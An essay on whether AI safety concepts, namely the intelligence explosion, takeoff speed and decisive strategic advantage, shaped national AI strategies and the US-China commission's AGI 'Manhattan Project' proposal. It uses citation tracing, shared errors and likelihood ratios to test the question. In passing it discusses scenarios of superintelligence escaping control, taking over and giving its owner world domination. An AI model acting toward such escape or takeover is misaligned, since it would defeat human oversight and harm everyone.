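# Tracing AI safety concepts into national strategy documents and investor rhetoric

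## The ideas being traced and what influence means

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, institutes and online forums that has worked since about 2000 on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The community writes much of its work about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Its members have argued that such systems could be extraordinarily powerful, might improve very quickly, and might escape their makers' control.

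Parts of that argument now appear in places the community did not write for. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a widespread American belief that a race with China is already under way. They cite President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

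Some people suspect that safety researchers, by warning how powerful AGI would be, taught states and investors that it was worth racing for. Testing this hypothesis requires exact versions of the ideas, because a loose version, such as "AI will matter a great deal", could have come from many sources.

### The intelligence explosion, takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that occurs because AI systems improve AI systems. The standard statement comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and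 human intelligence would fall far behind. Good had sketched the same idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote of an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

Good's 1965 paper, now cited as a warning, begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk, observes that later writers almost always leave out this sentence. They also tend to drop Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was already arguing for building the machine soon, so readers could have taken a motive for haste directly from this founding text, decades before the safety community existed. He later reversed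 himself. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and wrote that people would fail to stop the machines from taking over because of international competition.

AGI timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) repeated an argument that an ultraintelligent machine would come within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. More recent timelines have shortened quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade.

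Takeoff is a separate matter, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took care to keep it separate. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), takeoff is the period between human-level AI and radical superintelligence. It is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Someone can consistently expect AGI to be far off and the takeoff to be very fast. Bostrom wrote the speed as a ratio:

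rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies much of the design effort itself, optimization power grows as the AI improves. In one illustrative model, outside effort is a constant c and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's ability, so a more capable system is easier to improve. Ability first grows exponentially, as dI/dt = cI. When the AI's own effort is added, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I, and ability rises a thousandfold in about eighteen months. The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance, and Bostrom conceded that nobody had yet characterized well how recalcitrance changes as a system improves.

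The next idea, decisive strategic advantage, depends on takeoff speed. Bostrom defined such an advantage as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to let a machine intelligence project "achieve complete world domination". He found that the leader was about one to sixty months ahead of the nearest follower in six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher. A lead of that size would be decisive in a fast takeoff but would matter little in a slow one. In a takeoff of intermediate speed, a modest lead could still be enough. If progress were gradual for nine months, until the AI became the main source of its own improvement, and then explosive for three, a project with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival reached the explosive phase.

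In 2014, in the comments under Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without them. An official who speaks of decisive advantage while expecting gradual progress has kept Bostrom's conclusion without its premise of rapid change, which suggests that the official picked up the phrase without the argument.

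*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how these pieces combine into what it calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that AI will soon automate AI research, that the leader's margin will then widen on its own, and that the leader will turn it into military supremacy. Believers in a rival view, the extinction doctrine, largely share these expectations about speed and power, but they think nobody will be able to control superintelligence, whereas believers in dominance assume that whoever builds it will. The most plausible mechanism for the hypothesis is that a listener could accept everything the safety community said about power, discount what it said about control, and conclude that the right response was to build superintelligence first.

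### How a warning could encourage a race

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. An attention hazard is the special case in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary has countless ways to do harm, and public discussion of the most harmful ones narrows the search. In the case of AGI, a ministry or an investment fund would be choosing among technologies, and the discussion would point it to the one that might confer world domination.

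Drawing attention to an idea can be hazardous even if the idea is already public. The safety community could therefore have created an attention hazard if its writing made officials and investors notice the intelligence explosion, even though Good had published the idea in 1965. Bostrom allowed that efforts to study existential risk might do more harm than good, though he added that "one likes to believe" the opposite. His definition of an information hazard covers only true information. If superintelligence would not give its owner lasting dominance, then spreading the claim that it would is a different kind of mistake, even though it could start the same race.

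*Superintelligence* also forecasts how governments would react. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects. If prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence was close, he expected that the agencies would start monitoring researchers and that governments would nationalize projects that made enough progress. He thought that political elites who took the risk seriously might instead regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. Governments persuaded by a warning about AI can therefore restrict its development as well as race to advance it.

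Some members of the community warned early about the rhetoric of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that both the race narrative and a real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the centre's *Best Paper Award* notice. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh linked the rhetoric to real shifts in strategy, including competition between companies for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead in AI. The rhetoric still became increasingly prominent over the following years, according to McInerney (2024) in *Yellow Techno-Peril*.

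*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication on AI policy, traces American fear of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a national AI plan. It places the popularity of "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" in US policy circles later, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If this order is right, talk of a race began about five years before the safety community's ideas became popular there. Those ideas are therefore unlikely to have started it, though they may have changed what the race was for and how much seemed to depend on winning.

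This chronology is tentative. Transformer names no official who held the three ideas, and the remark it quotes about President Biden's senior staff concerns their preoccupation with China, which is compatible with many views about AGI. The article also explains "fast takeoffs" as the sudden arrival of AGI, whereas Bostrom's term covers what happens after it arrives. That change would suggest that officials had picked up the term in conversation if they made it themselves, but it is not evidence about them if the journalist made it. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risk.

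### Four things "influence" can mean

Arguments about whether the safety community influenced the race often stall because the two sides are defending different claims.

| Meaning | What it asserts | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A person uses the community's terms | Texts, speeches, citations |
| Belief | The person accepts the idea as true | Private notes, candid interviews, costly actions |
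| Decision | The person would have chosen differently without the idea | Records of who argued what, and when |
| Outcome | AI development went differently because of the decision | A comparison with what would otherwise have happened |

Evidence for one row does not establish the next. Words are the easiest to find and the easiest to use insincerely. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions from the government to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman used the vocabulary, but it is far from clear that anyone believed the claim. Exposure does not establish belief either, since an official can attend a briefing on AGI without being convinced.

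Whether a minister believes in the intelligence explosion is a poor guide to what the minister will do. Several of President Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, has called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the same administration is determined to win an AI race, which it defines as spreading American technology around the world. It is racing, at least in its own terms, without the belief that the hypothesis treats as the cause of racing. People who hold the extinction doctrine, meanwhile, fully accept the intelligence explosion and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence.

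To say that an idea caused a decision is to claim that the person would have chosen otherwise without it. The October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China are the best-documented candidate for such influence, because several people who worked on them had ties to the AI safety community. Those ties don't show whether the government would have imposed similar controls anyway for ordinary military reasons.

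The last step, from decision to outcome, is the one most often taken for granted. A commission can recommend a Manhattan Project for AGI without anyone building one. A government can also act on a belief in decisive advantage but change little because companies were already investing as fast as they could. Influence on outcomes matters most to people worried about the race, and it is the hardest kind to test.

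Four explanations other than influence recur throughout the subject. A common cause, such as a startling new AI model, may have prompted both the safety community's advocacy and the government's decision. Officials may have arrived at the idea independently, much as British government cryptographers worked out the methods of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. Companies that profit from government contracts or light regulation had a commercial interest in talk of a race, regardless of what the safety community wrote. Officials may also have used the idea to justify a decision they had already made for other reasons.

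### Weighing a piece of evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the finding favors neither.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain phrase appears in 60% of strategy documents whose authors borrowed an idea from the safety community and in 20% of comparable documents whose authors did not. Finding the phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, in favor of borrowing. A researcher multiplies their initial odds by this ratio. Even odds become 3 to 1, a 75% probability that the authors borrowed the idea. Odds of 1 to 9, a 10% probability, become 3 to 9, a probability of only 25%. If the phrase is missing, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, which lowers even odds to a probability of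 about 33%.

This is Bayesian reasoning, which Good and Turing also relied on at Bletchley Park. Barrat writes that the codebreakers used messages they had already broken to identify improbable settings of the German cipher machine, which narrowed the search.

The likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations, so evidence that a speaker borrowed a phrase is a poor guide to whether the speaker believes it. If believers and salespeople would each use the phrase 60% of the time, the ratio is 1, and the phrase is no evidence of sincerity, even if it is fair evidence of borrowing. Finding more phrases does not always help. Two phrases with a ratio of 3 each combine to give 9 only if they occur independently of each other, and two phrases copied from the same paragraph of the same report do not.

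In practice, the hard number to estimate is the 20%, which is how often the phrase appears without borrowing. Texts that cite Bostrom give some idea of how people write when they have borrowed from him. Estimating the 20% requires documents by people who thought seriously about advanced AI and national rivalry but had never encountered the safety community's work, and such people become rarer as that work circulates.

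## Telling borrowed terms from independently coined ones

To judge whether a phrase in a strategy document came from the safety community, a researcher can date the phrase, judge how distinctive it is, compare definitions, look for shared mistakes, run software that finds copied passages, and check older military and business usage. A match that passes all six checks is good evidence of borrowing.

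### Dates and distinctive wording

Writers can only borrow a phrase that already exists, so the first step is to compare the date of its earliest known appearance with the date of the document that seems to echo it. Drafting usually stops a little before the date on the cover, and footnotes can help show when it stopped. For example, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, dated its *Vision for Competitiveness* May 2024. One footnote cites an article of 16 April, so the staff were still adding material in the second half of April.

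Dates can also rule out a common cause. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* mentions AGI and was published on 22 September 2021, fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT, so public excitement about ChatGPT cannot explain the mention. The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 also mentions AGI, but its date rules out almost nothing, because President Trump signed it in December 2025, after companies, newspapers and politicians had used the term constantly for three years.

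The next question is how often comparable writers use the phrase without any contact with the safety community. Single words are poor search terms here because they also match unrelated uses. For example, a search for "race" near "intelligence" would turn up a sentence in the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October 2016 by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The sentence describes a future in which "machines quickly race far ahead of humans in intelligence", not competition between countries.

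"Intelligence explosion", which appears in the same sentence, is much stronger evidence of borrowing, because few people outside the discussion Good started have had reason to write it. The committee also put it in quotation marks, next to "singularity", which shows that its members knew they were using someone else's term.

### Definitions and shared mistakes

Two documents can use the same term to mean different things. The 2016 White House report defines AGI as human-level AI, a system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". SCSP sets a higher threshold that comes close to superintelligence, describing a model that can handle almost any task and draws on "knowledge that exceeds all of humanity". The shared term is therefore poor evidence that SCSP's staff took their idea of AGI from the earlier report.

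Writers also borrow ideas without the original terms, and a researcher who searches only for words will miss this. The 2016 committee described an AI that develops better systems, which then create systems with "yet greater intelligence, and so on". Good's argument has the same steps in the same order. Even if the committee had not used the phrase "intelligence explosion", the sequence would be fair evidence that the idea came from Good or from someone who had read him.

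Textual scholars faced a similar problem when working out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which, and they relied on shared errors. If two manuscripts omit the same line or garble the same name, and two scribes are unlikely to have made that mistake separately, then one was copied from the other or both descend from a lost copy that already had the mistake. Shared correct text told scholars little, since any two careful copies of the same work will agree.

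In one small modern example, the direction of borrowing is already known. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group in California, reprinted long extracts from the 2016 report in its post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), openly marking them as quotations. The post repeats the report's slip "in additional to", where the committee meant "in addition to". It also has the numbers 14 and 15 stuck to the ends of sentences, pointing to footnotes that the post does not contain. If MIRI had not marked the quotations, the shared slip would still have revealed a link between the two texts, and the footnote numbers would have shown that the post copied the report, because they make sense only in a document with footnotes.

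A shared error is weaker evidence of borrowing if people could easily make it on their own. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI, dates the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A later paper with the August date might have copied it from this review, but the state legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and anyone could confuse the two events.

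SCSP's threshold for AGI would be a better marker of borrowing. Its footnote credits a 2023 post by Sam Altman of OpenAI, but Altman wrote more simply of AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A later strategy paper that credited Altman with SCSP's wording about the knowledge of all humanity would almost certainly have taken both the wording and the credit from SCSP. Misreadings of safety concepts can also reveal borrowing. If several ministries explained "fast takeoff" in the mistaken way that Transformer did, they would probably share a source other than Bostrom's book, such as a briefing or a news article.

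### What text-matching software can find

Software can search thousands of documents for copied passages. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) applied an alignment method from genetics to bills in the US Congress and traced provisions of the 2010 Affordable Care Act to earlier bills. The method awards points for each word that two passages share in the same order, deducts points for substitutions and gaps, and returns the pair of passages with the highest total.

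Suppose that aligning two passages earns two points for each matching word and loses one for each substitution or gap. In May 2023 the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Three and a half months later, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (2023). All 22 words match, for a score of 44. Compared with Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", "decisive advantage" has two matches and one gap, for a score of 3, while "decisive edge" has one match and scores 2.

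A similarity score means little until the researcher knows how unrelated documents score against each other. Government papers share many stock phrases, so the threshold for borrowing must be higher than the scores those phrases produce on their own. The software would find von der Leyen's quotation at once, but it would probably miss the 2016 committee's account of the intelligence explosion, because the committee paraphrased. The method works better on legislation than on strategy documents, since people who draft bills deliberately copy whole clauses, while people who draft strategies reword what they borrow.

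### The case of "decisive"

Checking for older uses of a term can show that the borrowing went the other way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay on AGI titled "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, military and business people use that term for an understanding of one's surroundings detailed enough to plan by. A general who speaks of situational awareness is using military vocabulary that Aschenbrenner borrowed.

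"Decisive" has an even longer military history. Edward Creasy published *The Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World* in 1851. American joint doctrine uses "decisive point" for a place, event or function that gives a commander a marked advantage over an enemy. In this tradition, something decisive settles a battle, a campaign or at most a war, while Bostrom's definition goes much further, to world domination. Bostrom very likely built his term from the older vocabulary, so it is hard to tell whether an official is echoing Bostrom or Bostrom's sources.

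One way to tell a borrowed term from an independently coined one is to replace the phrase with Bostrom's definition and see whether the sentence still makes sense. The opening section of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024, says that American national security institutions developed radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion to gain a "decisive edge". None of these inventions gave the United States complete world domination, so the sentence would be false if the phrase had Bostrom's meaning.

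The drafters' description of AI also fits the older meaning. They described an American "head start", competitors who are "working hard to catch up", and the danger of losing ground to them. A country can lose a lead of that kind and win it back. They also expected steady improvements in algorithms, hardware, investment and data to keep making AI more powerful and more general, whereas Bostrom's argument depends on a sudden change.

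In its 2024 paper, SCSP used both "decisive advantage" and "decisive edge", and in each case the advantage came from "innovation power", a country's general ability to invent and adopt technology. AI is only part of that ability, and the staff attributed America's innovation power to the freedom to think, research, experiment and associate. They also called for a "decisive strategy" and described military aid to Russia as "decisive". They used the word so freely that they probably did not need Bostrom to suggest it.

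The table gives rough likelihood ratios for borrowing from Bostrom versus independent use, across four kinds of match. The ratios are based on judgment, and a search of defense documents from before 2014 could change them considerably.

| Match | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Decisive edge" in a defense document | About 1 | Ordinary military language |
| "Decisive advantage" in a defense document | 1 to 1.5 | Also ordinary, though closer in wording |
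| "Decisive strategic advantage" in a document about AI | 3 to 10 | Exact phrase, but a nuclear strategist could have assembled it |
| The exact phrase, together with rapid self-improvement and world domination | 30 or more | Words and argument both match |

A reader who initially put the probability of borrowing at 10% would raise it to no more than 14% after finding "decisive advantage", and to at least 77% after finding the phrase together with its argument. The memorandum's "decisive edge" would leave the estimate at 10%. A researcher could find hundreds of uses of "decisive" in American defense papers, but the word alone is not evidence of borrowing from Bostrom.

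### Grading official texts

Borrowing and adoption need separate grades because a writer can borrow an idea in order to reject it. The table lists evidence of borrowing from strongest to weakest.

| Text | Borrowing from the safety community | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | Certain | Moderate, for extinction risk |
| White House report, 2016 | Very strong | Considered, then set aside |
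| UK government strategy, 2021 | Strong | Moderate, for AGI risk |
| Defense authorization act, fiscal 2026 | Weak | Moderate, for AGI as something to plan for |
| SCSP paper, 2024 | Weak, for its race language | Strong, but by a think tank |
| White House memorandum, 2024, "decisive edge" | None | None |

Von der Leyen clearly borrowed the wording, since she presented the sentence as a quotation in her speech. She credited "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" without naming the Center for AI Safety, which supplied the text. It is less clear who persuaded her, because she may have quoted the sentence on the strength of who had signed it. According to the Center, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

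Bareis and colleagues observe that von der Leyen "literally echoed" the warning about extinction, and they treat her speech as a sign that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions". The quotation is certainly an echo, but the policies in the speech only partly support the larger claim. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in the political guidelines for her first term, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the warning was published. The warning is more likely to have influenced her call for an international scientific panel on AI, modeled on the climate panel. She also announced that Europe would let AI start-ups train models on its supercomputers, which encourages AI development and could be justified without any warning about extinction.

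The statement also contains no claim about national advantage. Someone who adopted it completely would have a reason to cooperate on reducing the risk and no particular reason to race. The clearest case of borrowing in the table therefore gives little support to the hypothesis that governments learned to compete from safety ideas.

The 2016 report has the distinctive phrase and the matching argument, and there is also a record of exposure. The White House science office ran a workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University in June 2016 and received 161 responses to a public request for information. MIRI published excerpts from several of them. Huw Price of the University of Cambridge discussed one of Good's papers on the ultraintelligent machine, including Good's attempt to estimate the machine's economic value using John Maynard Keynes as the benchmark. Nick Bostrom's institute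 at Oxford recommended research on overseeing AI systems, interrupting them, preventing them from gaming their objectives and teaching them human values. The institute's excerpt does not discuss a country gaining a decisive advantage.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. It added in a footnote that explosive growth in intelligence was "far from certain" and that machine intelligence might keep improving gradually even after it surpassed human intelligence. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the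 fears were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research.

Officials close to the president had heard about the intelligence explosion by 2016, understood it well enough to summarize it accurately, and decided that it could wait. That is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which officials hear about the idea and start to race. They did recommend that the government take the modest step of monitoring other countries' progress toward AI milestones. If the idea did change American policy later, something besides exposure must have changed first, such as the performance of AI systems or the state of relations with China.

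The British strategy gives the same ideas more weight, stating that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". "Aligned" is a technical term for an AI that pursues what people want, and Andrew Critch of MIRI had used "value alignment" in his 2016 response to the White House. But safety researchers usually write "misaligned" or "unaligned", while "non-aligned" more often describes countries that stayed out of the Cold War blocs. The unusual prefix suggests that a civil servant understood the idea and put it into different words. That person could have learned the idea without reading Bostrom, since DeepMind, the London AI company, had its own alignment researchers.

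Adoption earns a moderate grade because the UK government attached tasks to the sentence. The Office for Artificial Intelligence was to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI risks across government, and the center of government was to consider "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue. Other records would be needed to show how much of this officials carried out. The strategy opens with a plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower", while the pages on AI risk and long-term development come near the end, in the part about governance. The strategy expresses both ambition and worry, but it does not make the argument the hypothesis needs, that Britain must lead because AGI would be so powerful.

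The American defense act, by contrast, shows little evidence of borrowing and more of adoption. Section 1535 requires the secretary of defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess rivals' progress, and propose policies for adopting such systems and managing their risks. Congress assigned people to the question and gave them deadlines, which takes more commitment than using a phrase in a speech. But by late 2025, legislators could have picked up the term from almost any AI company or newspaper. Planning for AGI also requires only a belief that it is possible, just as armies plan for wars they do not expect.

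### What the date of the SCSP paper rules out

The language of an AGI race is plainest in SCSP's paper. SCSP wrote that other nations "will undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve" AGI, and that the United States must shape, develop and deploy it through a strategy drawing on the whole nation. It listed the Manhattan Project, the Space Race, the internet and the rapid rollout of Covid-19 vaccines as precedents. Later that year, a congressional commission used the Manhattan Project as its model for an AGI program.

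Aschenbrenner's essay also described a contest with China that the United States must win, but the published essay cannot have been the source, because SCSP published in May 2024 and the essay appeared in June. A private draft or a conversation could have reached the think tank earlier, but that claim would need evidence of contact. The arguments also differ. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow in about a year. SCSP's staff wrote that there might be no single development that resulted in AGI, and expected "cumulative progress" toward AI agents that can plan and act.

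Even if the essay was not a source for the SCSP paper, other work from the safety community could have been, since that community had been publishing for two decades. The paper shows signs of contact with this work. It cites a technical paper on how easily fine-tuning removes safety training from an openly available model, and it warns that unstable interactions between AI agents could be catastrophic. It also insists that "the AGI narrative does not predominantly focus on the risks", which suggests that its writers had encountered accounts that did. This evidence fits the selective reading of safety work that the hypothesis supposes, but it would fit equally well if SCSP's staff had learned about AGI from OpenAI and about its risks from newspapers.

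The paper also draws on NSC-68, the secret 1950 report that set out American strategy for the Cold War. The paper's authors named it as their model and summarized it as depicting a Soviet Union determined to achieve world domination. NSC-68 predates Good's first sketch of an intelligence explosion by nine years. Anyone who wanted to describe a struggle for global supremacy, with technology as the decisive factor, could find most of that story in NSC-68 without reading about AI.

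SCSP's leaders also wrote that they had been convinced since their work began in 2018, at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, that AI and technological rivalry with China were changing the distribution of power. They treated ChatGPT, which arrived four years later, as the visible start of an age that would lead to AGI. If that account is accurate, they were concerned about the rivalry before they connected it to AGI. One could check this against the report that SCSP published in 2022, before ChatGPT, on what losing the technology competition to China would look like. If the report doesn't mention AGI, the new technology is the most likely explanation for the 2024 language, but a developed argument about AGI in the report would make earlier safety writing a more plausible explanation.

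## Following citations and sources in strategy documents

Similar wording can show that two texts are related, but it seldom shows what a writer read, whereas footnotes sometimes do. A researcher can list the works cited in a strategy document, find out who wrote them, and check what sources those writers relied on.

### How citation tracing works

The researcher first decides which documents to study, for example every AI strategy that a dozen governments have published since 2016. This has to happen before anyone looks at the footnotes, because documents picked for citing Bostrom will make him look influential. The researcher then extracts every footnote, along with sources that appear only in the text, such as witnesses at hearings.

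The next step is to sort the cited authors into groups, and the result depends heavily on the sorting rule. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report that contains the call for an AGI "Manhattan Project", provides a small example. Twelve endnotes (199 to 210) support a passage comparing Chinese and American generative AI models, and they cite 12 different works a total of 25 times.

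| Kind of source | Works | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| News organizations | 7 | 16 |
| Think tanks | 2 | 4 |
| *Foreign Affairs* article | 1 | 3 |
| Companies | 2 | 2 |

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, once worked at Open Philanthropy, so a researcher might class the article as linked to the safety community. Safety-linked sources would then account for 8% of the works and 12% of the citations. Also counting RAND, because it has received Open Philanthropy money, would raise the share of works to 17%.

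These percentages don't show why the staff cited the article, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess". The staff used it to argue that a large Chinese model was overhyped. A report that urges a race can cite an author who has argued that the rival is weaker than it looks.

The researcher then traces each citation to its original source. The staff's statement that Chinese companies were at least a year behind leads to a *New York Times* story, which drew on interviews with more than a dozen engineers and industry insiders. Other citations lead to a dataset or an unsupported opinion.

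The last step is to compare the chapter with similar documents, and the natural baseline is the commission's own 2023 report. If works by safety-linked authors already made up 8% of those cited there, their presence in 2024 would not be evidence that these authors prompted the new recommendation. With only 12 works cited, a single article moves the share from zero to 8%, so a proper study would need hundreds of notes.

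### Policy-citation databases

Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019, automates much of this work. It collects documents from governments, intergovernmental bodies and think tanks, and links them to the research papers and policy documents they cite. In 2022 Martin Szomszor and Overton's founder, Euan Adie, compared its contents with the policy influence that researchers had reported to British funders. They judged the links good enough for citation analysis in some fields, and gave health, economics, social care and the environment as examples, but not AI or national security.

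AI safety is an awkward subject for such a tool because much of the community's best-known writing came out as books, blog posts and forum essays, which are harder to match automatically than journal papers. None of the 12 works in the table is a research paper, so a tool that recognized only research papers would find nothing there, though the staff cited Toner and her co-authors three times.

A researcher can measure such failures by checking a sample of documents by hand. Precision is the share of the database's links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the database found. Low recall is the bigger danger, because a disproportionate number of the missing links would probably involve safety writing.

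### The commission's AGI project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Its 2024 report, issued on 19 November, is 793 pages long. The Commission's summary, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), records that all 12 members approved the full report and that it made 32 recommendations.

The commissioners' first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a Pentagon priority rating for the supplies the project would need.

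The evidence for this proposal is hard to find. The technology chapter has 67 pages of text and 626 endnotes. About 26 of those pages and some 250 of the notes deal with AI, covering chips, computing power, models, data and military uses, but none of them mention AGI. The term appears in the recommendation, where the commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". They added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. They gave no source for either statement.

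The missing source matters less than it seems to, because none of the chapter's recommendations has an endnote. But the staff cited sources for other definitions. They described generative AI as models that "transmit algorithms into text", and the endnote cites explainers by McKinsey and Nvidia, so a reader can see what they garbled. For the meaning of "compute" they cited, among others, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked on AI safety and governance. Counting citations would make that paper look like safety influence on a report that recommends racing, although the staff used it only to help define a technical term.

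MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the AGI definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass". The same error in a later strategy paper would suggest that the wording came from MeriTalk, or from a text that copied it, even if the footnote cited the commission.

### Was there evidence of a Chinese race?

On the day the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US government.

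The journalist Garrison Lovely, who was writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, searched the report for support and found none. He counted only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. The Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 looked to him like ordinary industrial policy. He also pointed to technical mistakes, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", as signs that nobody with the right knowledge had checked the draft. (Lovely made a slip of his own when he gave the whole report 344 endnotes, barely half the number in this one chapter.)

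One reader replied that a plan from 2017 was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that people who get product names wrong can still be right about how much AGI would matter. The reader doubted that China was racing yet, but feared that an American push could make it start. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one.

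That answer goes too far if the commissioners had evidence they could not print. They received classified briefings, some from intelligence agencies, and could put the results in a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check. Still, the published chapter gives little hint of a Chinese lead, since it reports that most experts put the United States ahead in AI models.

A later interview makes secret evidence a less likely explanation. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that when he put "this idea on the table", he told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This precautionary argument does not require any evidence of a Chinese AGI program. Kuiken was speaking after models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Washington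 policymakers, which may have affected his memory.

The interview identifies Kuiken as the person who proposed the idea, which none of the 626 endnotes does. It is less clear where he got it. He told Axios that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", which fits a general impression of the industry better than it fits any particular text. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had the capability than China's. This is the selective reading that the hypothesis requires, but because a journalist raised the danger, his answer does not show that he had considered it in 2024.

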